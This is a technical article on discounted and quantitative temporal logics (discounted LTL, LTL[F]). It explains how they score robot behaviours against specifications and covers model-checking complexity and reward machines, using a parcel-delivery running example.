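# Discounted and quantitative temporal logics: scoring how well a behaviour satisfies a specification

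## What does a true-or-false specification leave undecided?

Discounted and quantitative temporal logics are formal languages for scoring how well the behaviour of a system, such as a program or robot, meets a specification. They extend linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying programs. An LTL formula is either true or false of a given behaviour. The quantitative logics instead assign the behaviour a number, usually between 0 and 1, so one acceptable behaviour can score higher than another.

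Engineers use LTL mainly for model checking and reinforcement learning. In model checking, an algorithm decides whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies an LTL formula. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act, and the formula serves as its goal. In both uses, the formula does not distinguish between behaviours that satisfy it.

### Traces and formulas

LTL divides time into steps numbered 0, 1, 2, …. An atomic proposition is a variable that is true or false at each step, for instance d for "the delivery sensor is on". A trace lists the set of propositions that are true at each step. If d is the only proposition, the trace ∅, ∅, {d}, ∅, ∅, … describes a sensor that is on only at step 2. Traces are infinite unless stated otherwise.

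Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and with four temporal operators:

- X φ, "next", holds if φ is true at the following step. Evaluated at step 0, X d means that the sensor is on at step 1.
- F φ, "eventually", holds if φ is true now or at some later step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write the Mountain Car exercise, in which a car has to get to the top of a hill, as F goal.
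- G φ, "always", holds if φ is true now and at every later step. Cart-Pole, the exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, becomes G up.
- φ U ψ, "until", holds if ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, use ¬b U g for reaching a goal g without touching a bad state b on the way.

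Operators can be nested, so F G up means that a pendulum eventually swings upright and then stays there. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means "there is no step at which φ fails". A logic that changes how U works therefore also changes F and G.

F d sets no deadline. A sensor that first comes on at step 1,000,000 satisfies the formula as well as one that comes on at step 1, and no finite wait can prove the formula false.

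### Policies and rewards

The trace a robot produces depends partly on the actions it chooses and partly on chance. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and whether it still holds the parcel, and the action "drive forward" might move it one square with probability 0.95 and leave it in place otherwise. A policy is a rule that picks the action, possibly at random. For example, part of a policy might be "in the corridor, drive forward". A labelling function maps each state to the propositions true in it, so every run of a policy yields a trace.

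The satisfaction probability of a policy π for a formula φ is the chance that π produces a trace on which φ is true:

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ],

where τ is the run and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it does not. A robot that reaches the door nine times in ten, and otherwise gets stuck for good, satisfies F d with probability 0.9. This is still the usual yardstick: *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from logical specifications, defines an optimal policy as one that maximises this probability.

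Most reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward, a number r_t that the learner receives at each step t. The learner maximises the expected discounted sum r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 3 contributes 0.9³ = 0.729 to the sum.

A reward machine connects formulas to rewards using a finite-state machine that reads the trace and outputs a reward on each transition. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee for an office. The machine stays in its starting state, where the reward is 0, until the robot picks up coffee. It then moves to a state in which reaching the office gives a reward of 1. If the robot breaks a decoration at any point, the episode ends with no reward. The reward for entering the office is therefore 1 or 0 depending on what happened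 earlier, so it can't be based on the robot's position alone.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, describe the standard way to get such a machine from a true-or-false formula: translate the formula into an automaton and give a reward of 1 on acceptance and 0 everywhere else. For F d, the automaton needs only two states, "not yet delivered" and "delivered", and gives the reward of 1 on the transition from the first to the second. They report that Boolean semantics dominate the literature, and they object mainly on practical grounds, because a learner that gets no reward until it has satisfied the whole formula has very little to learn from. A graded value can therefore serve two purposes, to show which behaviour is better and to give the learner feedback along the way, and a score that serves one well may serve the other badly.

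### Three deliveries

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel. The designer writes F d, where d is a delivery sensor's reading, and the robot could produce any of three traces.

| Trace | First step with d | Parcel | F d |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (prompt) | 2 | upright | true |
| S (slow) | 10 | upright | true |
| D (dumped) | 1 | on its side | true |

The designer prefers P, but the formula is true on all three, and the two-state reward machine, without discounting, gives each a total reward of 1.

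The trace records the step at which d first holds, but the truth value of F d does not depend on which step that is. The trace includes the parcel's orientation only if the robot has a second sensor and the labelling function has a proposition for orientation, say u for "upright". Even then, F d does not mention u.

Two traces, or two policies, tie under an objective when it gives them the same value. A Boolean specification gives traces only two values, so all satisfying traces tie, and so do all violating traces. Policies tie when they have the same probability of satisfying the specification. If one policy always produces P, another always produces S and a third always produces D, all three have satisfaction probability 1, and so does a policy that chooses among them at random.

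A true-or-false specification can also leave policies tied when they all fail, even if some fail much sooner than others. Littman and colleagues consider the formula G g, "stay in the good state forever", in an MDP with two actions, each of which keeps the agent in the good state with some fixed probability per step. If both probabilities are below 1, the agent is certain to leave eventually whichever action it repeats, so both policies satisfy G g with probability 0. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.5, the agent stays for about 1,000 steps on average under the first policy and 2 under the second, but the objective gives both policies the same value.

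Ranking policies by satisfaction probability ignores how they satisfy the specification, both when the probabilities tie and when they differ, even slightly. A policy that dumps the parcel at the door every time scores 1, so it ranks above a policy that scores 0.99 because it delivers the parcel promptly and upright 99 times in 100 and loses it once.

Some ties are acceptable, because the designer may have no view on, for example, whether the robot turns left or right around a pillar. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several meanings of "task". One is a set of acceptable policies, all equally good, which a Boolean objective fits well. Another is an ordering of trajectories, which expresses how a goal should be reached as well as whether it should be. The ordering may be partial, so the designer of the parcel robot can place P above both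 S and D without deciding which of those is worse. However, the paper proves that some orderings cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current transition.

### Which of the tied policies a learner returns

Learning algorithms search for a policy with the highest value, and there is often more than one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term "argmax tie" for the case in which several actions attain the optimal value. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated return for every pair of state and action, and the finished policy takes the action with the largest entry in each state. If two actions lead to equal returns, their entries approach the same number, and the choice between them depends on accidents such as the starting values in the table, the route the robot happened to find first, the random seed, or the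 code that picks among equal entries. If the specification is F d, a learner that returns the policy behind trace D has therefore made no error.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) reports such ties in trained policies. In OfficeWorld, a small grid, an agent must collect coffee and mail in either order and bring them to an office. All 300 policies compared satisfied the formula with probability 1 and earned exactly the same return, but about half collected the coffee first and the rest collected the mail first. This tie is harmless because nobody minds which comes first.

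The accidents need not be evenly spread, though. In a second grid, FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained agents on two reward functions that provably have the same set of optimal policies. One gave reward only for satisfying the formula, and the other added intermediate rewards that cancel out over an episode. Agents trained on the first tended to avoid an optional square, while agents trained on the second tended to use it. So the training method can consistently push agents towards one of several tied policies while the specification stays fixed. The ties can be checked because these environments are tiny and have exact solutions. It is an open question how far the same tendencies carry over to large neural networks.

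Ties also make it hard to tell what a formula contributed. Bacchiani proves that if a policy satisfies a strict formula with probability 1, it is also optimal for every weaker formula that the strict one implies. For example, F (d ∧ u), "eventually delivered and upright", implies F d, "eventually delivered". A robot trained on F d may well deliver parcels upright, and it may stop doing so after retraining with a different seed. We could not learn anything about the specification from either result.

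Researchers who noticed the problem have often handled it outside the logic. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses a separate cost, such as time or energy, to choose among the policies with the highest probability of satisfying the specification. In one worked example, a policy that picks among the safe moves with equal probability has an average cost of 5 per step, while another with the same satisfaction probability gets arbitrarily close to 4.

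In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) start from a reward scheme called eventual discounting, which discounts successive visits to the automaton's accepting states but not the steps between them. Under that scheme, every policy that is sure to reach a gets the same return for F a, however long it takes. They change the reward to discount every step, so that faster policies get a higher return, and accept that the best policy may then have a slightly lower chance of satisfying the formula. This objective is already graded, but the grading is in the reward and the formula remains Boolean.

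### How soon, and which way

Discounted and quantitative temporal logics build the grading into the formula. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman argue for this in *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (2014), using the specification G (request → F (grant ∨ deny)), which requires that a grant or a denial eventually follow every request. A system satisfies it whether it answers at once, answers after a very long wait, denies every request, or never receives one.

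They separate two aspects of quality. Temporal quality concerns how long an eventuality takes to come true. Propositional quality concerns which way of satisfying the formula occurs, and how fully. For example, a designer might score a grant higher than a denial. In the parcel example, P and S differ only in temporal quality. P and D differ in propositional quality because the parcel lands differently, and D is also one step better in temporal quality.

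A stricter formula sometimes solves the problem. F (d ∧ u) excludes D if the robot can sense u, but P and S still tie. The deadline d ∨ X d ∨ X X d, "delivered by step 2", separates them because it is true on P and false on S, but it is also true on D. If the specification requires both an upright parcel and the deadline, only P passes, but an upright delivery at step 3 now counts the same as no delivery at all. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) argue in *Discounting in LTL* that any such use of X divides the future into finitely many zones, which cannot capture the difference between near and far.

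Some logics therefore use numbers instead of a true-or-false verdict. Discounted LTL gives an eventuality a lower value the longer it takes to be fulfilled. Geometric LTL has a related effect because each temporal operator expires at a random step. Quality operators assign weights to the different ways of satisfying a formula.

Any of these can break the tie between P and S in favour of P. But a value that depends only on how early d comes true also ranks D above P, because the sensor came on one step sooner when the robot dropped the parcel. A learner that might have returned D by accident under the Boolean objective would now be steered towards D over P. The question for each graded logic is therefore whether its value breaks ties the way the designer wants.

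## How does discounted LTL score the timing of an event?

Discounted LTL multiplies the value of an event by a weight that shrinks with every step of delay. In LTL^disc[D], which Almagor and colleagues introduced in *Discounting in LTL*, the designer chooses a set D of discounting functions. Each function η takes the number of steps waited, i, and returns a weight between 0 and 1 that must decrease at every step and tend to 0. The exponential function λ^i qualifies for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, and so does 1/(i+1), which drops quickly at first and then much more slowly. A deadline function that stays at 1 for ten steps and then falls to 0 does not qualify, because it doesn't decrease at every step.

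The logic keeps all the operators of ordinary LTL and adds a discounted until, U_η, for each η in D. A designer can therefore discount one part of a specification but not another.

### From a trace to a number

Let V_i(φ) be the graded value of φ on the part of the trace that starts at step i, so that V_0(φ) is its value on the whole trace. An atomic proposition has value 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. The remaining rules are:

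- V_i(¬φ) = 1 − V_i(φ)
- V_i(φ ∨ ψ) = max( V_i(φ), V_i(ψ) )
- V_i(X φ) = V_{i+1}(φ)
- V_i(φ U ψ) = sup over k ≥ 0 of min( V_{i+k}(ψ), min over j < k of V_{i+j}(φ) )
- V_i(φ U_η ψ) = sup over k ≥ 0 of min( η(k)·V_{i+k}(ψ), min over j < k of η(j)·V_{i+j}(φ) )

The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when one exists. The value of φ ∧ ψ is the minimum of the values of φ and ψ, because φ ∧ ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ). In formulas without U_η, every value is 0 or 1 and the rules reduce to those of ordinary LTL.

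In the rule for U_η, each k is a possible step at which ψ comes true. The rule multiplies the value of ψ at step k by η(k), reduces the result if φ had too low a value at any earlier step, and takes the highest result over all k. For example, the formula ¬b U_η g means "reach the goal g without touching b". Its value is η(n) if the trace first reaches g at step n and avoids b until then, and 0 if b comes first.

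As in ordinary LTL, F_η φ abbreviates true U_η φ, and G_η φ abbreviates ¬F_η ¬φ. With exponential discounting we can write these as F_λ and G_λ. In F_λ p the left side of the until is always true, so the steps before k contribute only the weights λ^0, …, λ^(k−1), which are all larger than λ^k. Candidate k therefore has value λ^k if p holds at step k, and 0 otherwise. The earliest step at which p holds gives the largest value, so F_λ p has value λ^n if p first holds at step n, and 0 if p never holds.

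If p first fails at step m, then F_λ ¬p has value λ^m and G_λ p has value 1 − λ^m. If p never fails, G_λ p has value 1. With λ = 0.9, a pole that falls at step 1 scores 0.1, one that falls at step 10 scores 0.65, and one that falls at step 50 scores 0.995.

The parcel traces now receive different scores:

| Trace | First step with d | F d | F_λ d | F_λ (d ∧ u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (prompt) | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
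| S (slow) | 10 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D (dumped) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

F_λ d ranks P above S, but it ranks the dumped parcel above both. Any other discounting function would give the same order. The scores in the last column give the right order, but computing them requires the sensor for "upright".

The discounting function affects how far apart the scores are. A delivery at step 100 scores about 0.00003 under F_λ d with λ = 0.9, barely above the 0 for a parcel that never arrives. Almagor and colleagues also define an operator whose value tends towards a chosen number z instead of 0. Their example is a scheduler that may run a defragmentation tool when it has time to spare. With z = 1/2, a trace on which the tool never runs scores 0.5, and one on which it runs at step i scores 0.5 + 0.5·η(i), so running the tool raises the score, but never running it doesn't count as a failure.

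### From traces to systems and policies

A model checker scores a whole system, which can usually produce many traces. It represents the system as a Kripke structure, a finite graph whose nodes are states labelled with propositions and whose edges are possible moves with no probabilities attached. The system's value is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the values of its traces. A robot that can produce P, S or D therefore has value 0.35 for F_λ d, however rarely it is slow.

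For an MDP, *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses the expected value instead. A policy that produces each of the three traces a third of the time then scores about 0.69.

Expected values also distinguish between policies that all eventually fail. Littman and colleagues' two actions both scored 0 for G g, but under G_λ g with λ = 0.9, always choosing the safer action has an expected value of about 0.99, and always choosing the riskier one has an expected value of about 0.18.

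### Competing and nested requirements

Since "and" takes the minimum, conflicting requirements produce a compromise. Alur and colleagues consider G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, "keep p true, and make p false", for an agent that can leave a p-state once and cannot return. The Boolean version is false on every trace. In the discounted version, leaving at step k scores the smaller of 1 − λ^k and λ^k, which is largest when λ^k is closest to one half. With λ = 0.9, the best policy leaves at step 7 and scores 0.48. With λ = 0.99, it leaves at step 69. The policy has to count the steps, so a discount factor closer to 1 requires more memory.

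Nesting can change what a formula means in a less obvious way. The Boolean formula F G p requires p to become true at some point and stay true forever. For the discounted version F_λ1 G_λ2 p, Alur and colleagues describe the value in terms of blocks, unbroken stretches of steps on which p holds. A block that starts at step n and lasts m steps is worth

λ1^n · (1 − λ2^m),

and the trace gets the value of its best block. The factor λ1 penalises a late start, and λ2 determines how much extra length is worth.

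Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and p holds in three blocks of a trace. The first block covers steps 0 and 1 and scores 1 · (1 − 0.81) = 0.19. The second starts at step 5, lasts ten steps, and scores 0.59 · 0.65 ≈ 0.38. The third starts at step 20, never ends, and scores 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12. The trace gets the highest of these scores, 0.38, although only the endless block makes F G p true. Without that block, the trace violates F G p but still scores 0.38. A trace with only the endless block satisfies F G p and scores 0.12, so discounting both operators ranks the violating trace above the satisfying one.

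LTL^disc[D] avoids this problem by letting the designer discount only the outer operator. In F_λ G p, a block of p that ends scores 0, and a permanent block that starts at step n scores λ^n. The satisfying trace still scores 0.12, and the violating trace's score drops to 0.

Discounting only the inner operator, as in G F_λ p, is also useful. The longest wait for p from any step on the trace determines the formula's value, so one long gap lowers the score permanently. If the gaps grow without bound, the value is 0 even though p occurs infinitely often.

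Almagor and colleagues use this pattern to specify the quality of a lossy disk, whose bits flip at random. An error-correcting procedure repairs the disk, but it works on the entire contents at once. It causes additional errors at first and fixes more bits the longer it runs. Their formula is

G F_η (init ∧ ¬F_μ terminate),

where init marks the start of the procedure and terminate its end. If the next start is w steps away and that run lasts r steps, the run is worth η(w) · (1 − μ(r)). The score is therefore higher when the procedure starts often and runs for a long time.

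Suppose both functions are 0.9^i, and the procedure starts every 10 steps and runs for 8. The worst position is just after a start, 9 steps before the next one, so the disk scores 0.39 · 0.57 ≈ 0.22. If the system aborts a single run after one step, the next good run is 19 steps away from the worst position, and the score of the whole trace falls to about 0.08. Almagor and colleagues consider this worst-case scoring appropriate, since even one very short run causes many errors.

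The score is only a proxy for the number of correct bits, and the formula does not measure those errors. If the system had skipped the aborted run, the wait for the next good run would still be 19 steps and the score would still be 0.08, although the aborted run leaves the disk in a worse state.

### Checking a system against a threshold

Model checking for ordinary LTL searches for a counterexample. The algorithm translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite trace if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading the trace. It then combines the automaton with the system and looks for a trace that the system can produce and the automaton accepts. If no such trace exists, the system satisfies the formula.

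The graded version of the problem is to decide whether the system's value is at least a threshold v, so a counterexample is a trace with a value below v. This is difficult because F_λ d can take infinitely many values (1, 0.9, 0.81, …), while a Büchi automaton has finitely many states. An automaton that tracked the exact value would have to count steps without limit.

Almagor and colleagues build an automaton in which each state is an assertion about the rest of the trace, such as "F_λ d > 0.5". Suppose λ = 0.9 and the automaton reads a step without d. The delay multiplies the score by 0.9, so the rest of the trace must now satisfy F_λ d > 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556. Further steps without d raise the threshold to 0.617, 0.686, 0.762, 0.847 and 0.941. After the seventh such step it is 1.045, and the automaton rejects because no score can exceed 1. Seven assertions are therefore enough, one for each delivery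 step from 0 to 6. Direct calculation gives the same cutoff, since 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53 is above 0.5 and 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48 is below it.

In *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014) call this cut-off an event horizon, the time after which no event can change the answer.

A threshold of 0 has no such horizon, because 0.9^n is positive for every n. In that case the algorithm replaces the discounted formula with a Boolean one. F_λ d > 0 holds exactly when F d is true, so the algorithm can use an ordinary LTL automaton.

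The replacement is not always exact. On a trace where p holds at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, G F p is true, but G F_λ p has value 0 because the gaps keep growing. The two formulas agree on every lasso. A lasso is a trace with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever, so its gaps cannot keep growing. Agreement on lassos is enough for model checking because a Büchi automaton that accepts at least one trace also accepts a lasso.

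When a formula has several parts, the automaton must track several assertions at once, and tracking every possible set of them could take exponentially more states. But many of these sets are redundant. For example, "F_λ d > 0.6" implies "F_λ d > 0.5", so the algorithm can drop the weaker assertion. The number of states therefore grows only polynomially at this stage. Finally, the algorithm builds the automaton for ¬φ > 1 − v, which is equivalent to φ < v, and searches for a lasso that the system can produce.

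The size of the automaton depends on how quickly the discounting function approaches 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the last delivery step that scores above the threshold is 6 for λ = 0.9, 68 for λ = 0.99 and 692 for λ = 0.999. With a threshold of 0.001, 0.9^i stays above the threshold through step 65, and 1/(i+1) through step 998.

For exponential discounting, the number of states is at most exponential in the length of the input, which includes the formula, the discount factors and the threshold. The search can generate states as it needs them, without storing the whole automaton, so it uses memory only polynomial in that length. This places the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Ordinary LTL model checking is already among the hardest problems in PSPACE, so the discounted problem is PSPACE-complete too. The two problems therefore have the same worst-case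 complexity class, although a discount factor close to 1 can still make the automaton large in practice.

Synthesis, constructing a controller that meets the specification whatever inputs it receives, is partly solved. If some finite-state controller keeps the value strictly above v on every trace, Almagor and colleagues' algorithm can construct one that keeps it at v or higher.

There may be no best possible trace. Suppose a robot can leave its dock at any step, p holds while it is docked, and the specification is G_λ p ∧ F ¬p, where F is undiscounted. Leaving at step m scores 1 − λ^m, so waiting one more step always scores higher, but never leaving scores 0. The supremum is therefore 1, and no trace reaches it. Nakagawa and Hasuo instead look for a trace whose value is within a chosen margin ε of the supremum. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, leaving at step 44 is good enough.

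### Why averages make the problem undecidable

A designer may want to trade one requirement off against another instead of taking the minimum. Nakagawa and Hasuo give the example F_η φ ⊕ G_η' ¬ψ, where ⊕ averages two values. The formula gives equal weight to reaching φ soon and to delaying ψ as long as possible.

Model checking stays in PSPACE when averaging is added to LTL without discounting. But Almagor and colleagues prove that combining averaging with even one discounting function makes several problems undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve them correctly for every input. These problems include threshold model checking and validity, the question of whether a formula's value exceeds v on every possible trace.

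The proof uses discounting to count and averaging to compare the counts. Consider a trace that begins with i steps of a, followed by j steps of b. The formula a U_η ¬a has value η(i), because a first fails at step i. Let A stand for this formula, and B for a similar one with value η(j). Then

(A ⊕ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ⊕ B)

has value 1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2. This equals 1/2 exactly when i = j, and is smaller otherwise. With η(i) = 0.9^i, comparing 2 with 3 gives 0.4595, and comparing 50 with 51 gives 0.4997.

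A formula that can test whether two counts are equal can also test whether a trace correctly records a computation. Almagor and colleagues use a two-counter machine, a program that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and jump depending on whether a counter is zero. They write the machine's run as a trace and construct a formula whose value reaches 1/2 only if both counters have the right value after every instruction and the machine halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts, so none can decide in general whether a formula's value reaches 1/2 on some trace.

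An event horizon does not help here because the threshold lies exactly at the value that separates correct records from incorrect ones. Errors in large counters change the value only slightly, but even the smallest error changes the answer. Allowing a margin of error makes the problem manageable again. Nakagawa and Hasuo prove that their near-optimal search still works with the average operator, and with any other operator that is continuous and never decreases when its inputs increase. Averaging substantially increases the computation required. Multiplying a formula's value by a constant is much less demanding, as it leaves even exact threshold checking decidable.

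### Earlier and later discounted logics

Discounting in verification is older than LTL^disc[D]. In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argued that for a system that runs forever, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. They developed discounted versions of system properties, including a discounted μ-calculus, a logic that defines properties by repeated application of a rule. In their theory, a small change to a system changes its values only slightly, and an algorithm can compute the values to any desired precision. Discounted LTL formulas can be translated into this calculus, but Almagor and colleagues point out that the translation can make them exponentially longer and yields approximate values, whereas their own method answers the threshold question exactly.

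In *Model checking discounted temporal properties* (2005; conference version 2004), de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues added discounting to CTL, a logic that describes the tree of a system's possible futures instead of single traces. They found that two standard definitions of CTL, one based on paths and one on repeated application of a rule, agree without discounting but give different values with it. CTL is less expressive than LTL, but model checking discounted CTL takes polynomial time even with weighted averages, which make the problem undecidable for discounted LTL.

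In 2012 Mandrali introduced a discounted LTL that discounts every temporal operator and adds up the discounted values instead of taking the best one. The 2014 logic takes the best value and also has undiscounted operators, which make it possible to write F_λ G p. Almagor and colleagues combined discounting and quality operators in a 2016 journal article.

The 2023 logic of Alur and colleagues takes the supremum, as the 2014 logic does, but returns to discounting every temporal operator, with an exponential discount factor strictly below 1. This includes "next", so X_λ p is worth λ when p holds at step 1. A designer can no longer require, without discounting, that something hold forever. The benefit is that events far in the future have little effect on the value, which matters for learning.

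*Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) extended discounting to several agents with different goals. Strategy logic can express statements such as "there is a strategy for Ann that works whatever Bob does", and the discounted version can give each agent its own discounting function. These functions can be flat in places rather than strictly decreasing.

In one example, Ann and Bob consider three candidates for a job in turn and hire a candidate only if both vote yes. Bob's goal loses half its value with each step. Ann's loses value more slowly, falling to 1/(i+1) after i steps, but hiring the second candidate is worth 1 to her whenever it happens. Hiring the first candidate gives each of them 0.5. In an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In one such equilibrium, Ann rejects the first candidate and both accept the second, so Ann gets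 1 and Bob gets 0.25. Model checking remains PSPACE-complete if strategies depend only on the current state. If strategies can use the whole history, model checking with exponential discounting has the same complexity as for ordinary strategy logic.

Work on discounted sums shows how much the finite automaton of the 2014 logic depends on the supremum. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) studies automata that read a sequence of whole-number rewards and determine which of several intervals contains the discounted sum. Building on an earlier result for single thresholds, the paper shows that such automata exist for all rational interval boundaries only if 1/λ is a whole number, which holds for λ = 1/2 but not for λ = 0.9.

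The reason is how the requirement changes at each step. For F_λ d, each step without d divides the requirement by λ, so it soon exceeds 1 and the automaton can stop. For a sum, the automaton subtracts each reward from the requirement before dividing by λ. These subtractions can keep the requirement achievable forever. Unless 1/λ is a whole number, the requirement may also take a new value at every step, and a finite set of states cannot record infinitely many values.

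Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, find a similar limit for monitors, programs that watch a running system and report whether a discounted sum lies in a target range. A monitor that never gives a wrong verdict cannot work with finite memory. If the monitor may err when the sum is within ε of the edge of the range, it needs only a bounded number of observations.

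## How do quality operators score fuller satisfaction?

Discounting bases the score on when something happens, and it can't give partial credit for an outcome that is only partly successful. F_0.9 (d ∧ u) gives a parcel dumped on its side 0, the same as a parcel that never arrives. A designer who thinks the dumped parcel deserves some credit, but less than an upright one, needs a way to express this in the formula.

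The logic LTL[F] scores satisfaction using quality operators, which take the place of "and", "or" and "not". Each operator is a function that takes one or more numbers between 0 and 1 and returns another such number. The F in the name is the set of these functions, which the designer chooses, and is unrelated to the operator F, "eventually". The fullest account of LTL[F] is the 2016 version of *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, which Almagor and colleagues published in the *Journal of the ACM*.

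### Scaling and averaging

The temporal operators X and U keep the undiscounted rules of the previous section. A quality operator f acts on the values of its subformulas at the current step:

V_i( f(φ₁, …, φ_k) ) = f( V_i(φ₁), …, V_i(φ_k) )

If the set contains only 1 − x, the maximum and the minimum, the result is ordinary LTL. Two further operators do most of the work in the examples:

- Scaling by a constant c: V_i(∇_c φ) = c · V_i(φ)
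- Weighted average with weight w: V_i(φ ⊕_w ψ) = w · V_i(φ) + (1 − w) · V_i(ψ)

Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, illustrate the average with a system that receives requests and issues grants. Ideally a grant comes at once and lasts for two steps:

G( req → (grant ⊕_{2/3} X grant) )

| Grant at the step of the request | Grant at the next step | Value for that request |
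|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 2/3 |
| no | yes | 1/3 |
| no | no | 0 |

A step without a request has value 1, because the value of φ → ψ is the larger of 1 − V(φ) and V(ψ). G takes the minimum over all steps, so one delayed grant among a thousand perfect ones lowers the trace's value to 1/3. A grant that comes two steps late scores 0, the same as no grant.

The journal article uses the same formula with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Both versions rank the four outcomes in the same order, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either pair of weights.

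Combining scaling with "or" expresses a different preference. In G( req → (grant ∨ ∇_{3/4} X grant) ), an immediate grant scores 1 and a grant only at the next step scores 3/4. Because "or" takes the maximum, granting at both steps still scores 1, while in the averaged formula the second grant adds 1/3.

Scaling lowers the most that a subformula can contribute. Almagor and colleagues also define an operator ▼_c that limits the damage when a subformula fails. Its value is c·x + (1 − c), where x is the value of the subformula. They use it for a vending machine that must always have coffee or tea, and should preferably have both:

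G( (coffee ∨ tea) ∧ ▼_{3/4} (coffee ∧ tea) )

The machine scores 1 if it never runs out of either drink, 1/4 if it sometimes runs out of one, and 0 if it ever runs out of both at once. For a less serious requirement, such as having coins for change, one suggestion is ▼_{1/8}, under which a violation still leaves a score of 7/8.

The set can also contain any other function. In *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, for example, a function computes the temperature of a server room from the heat of each server. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) mentions lexicographic ordering, in which a less important goal matters only when the more important ones are tied. A designer can also use scaling to lower the score of traces on which no request ever arrives.

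### Finitely many values

Unlike F_λ d, an LTL[F] formula can take only finitely many values. A proposition has two possible values. X moves a value from one step to another, and U selects one of its subformulas' values by taking minima and maxima, so neither creates a new value. Only a quality operator can create one, and it has finitely many combinations of inputs, so it has finitely many outputs. In the grant formula, two propositions with two values each give four combinations, which produce the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

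Almagor and colleagues prove that a formula with n symbols can take at most 2^n values. The number can grow exponentially. In p₁ ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ (p₃ ⊕ …)), where each ⊕ weights its two sides equally, p₁ contributes 1/2, p₂ contributes 1/4, and so on, like the digits of a binary fraction. Ten propositions give more than 500 values.

Since the list of values is finite, a graded formula amounts to a stack of Boolean ones. For the grant formula the stack has three layers:

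- The value is at least 1/3 exactly when G( req → (grant ∨ X grant) ) is true.
- The value is at least 2/3 exactly when G( req → grant ) is true.
- The value is 1 exactly when G( req → (grant ∧ X grant) ) is true.

A model checker could translate every graded formula this way, but the Boolean formulas can be exponentially longer than the original. Almagor and colleagues therefore build a Büchi automaton directly. Each of its states assigns a value to every subformula. The values must agree with the quality operators, and from one step to the next they must obey

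V_i(φ U ψ) = max( V_i(ψ), min( V_i(φ), V_{i+1}(φ U ψ) ) ).

This rule alone would let the automaton assign 1 to F d at every step even if d never becomes true. The acceptance condition prevents this by requiring the value assigned to each "until" to equal the value of its right-hand side infinitely often.

The automaton has at most 2^(n²) states, so model checking stays in PSPACE as long as the quality operators are easy enough to compute. The algorithm can also find the system's exact value by trying each possible value in turn, whereas the method for discounted LTL only compares the value with a threshold.

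LTL[F] can distinguish only finitely many delays, but this is enough to approximate discounting. Almagor and colleagues replace every discount weight of at most ε with 0, which changes a formula's value by less than ε times its length. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, only the weights for steps 0 to 43 remain. An LTL[F] formula with nested "next" operators can express these weights, so the exact methods for model checking and synthesis apply to the approximate formula.

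### Repairing the parcel formula

To value a parcel on its side at half an upright one, the designer can combine discounting with scaling:

F_0.9 ( d ∧ (u ∨ ∇_{1/2} True) )

The part in the inner brackets has value 1 if the parcel is upright and 1/2 if it isn't.

| Trace | First step with d | F_0.9 d | F_0.9 (d ∧ u) | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (prompt) | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
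| S (slow) | 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D (dumped) | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Never delivered | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P now ranks first, and a dumped parcel scores higher than no parcel. Threshold checking still works because scaling is equivalent to one step of discounting.

The formula also ranks D above S, whether or not the designer has a view on that, because any two numerical scores can be compared. By choosing 1/2 and 0.9, the designer has also decided that an upright delivery makes up for a delay of up to six steps. For example, an upright delivery at step 7 scores 0.48 and beats a dump at step 1, which scores 0.45, but an upright delivery at step 8 scores only 0.43.

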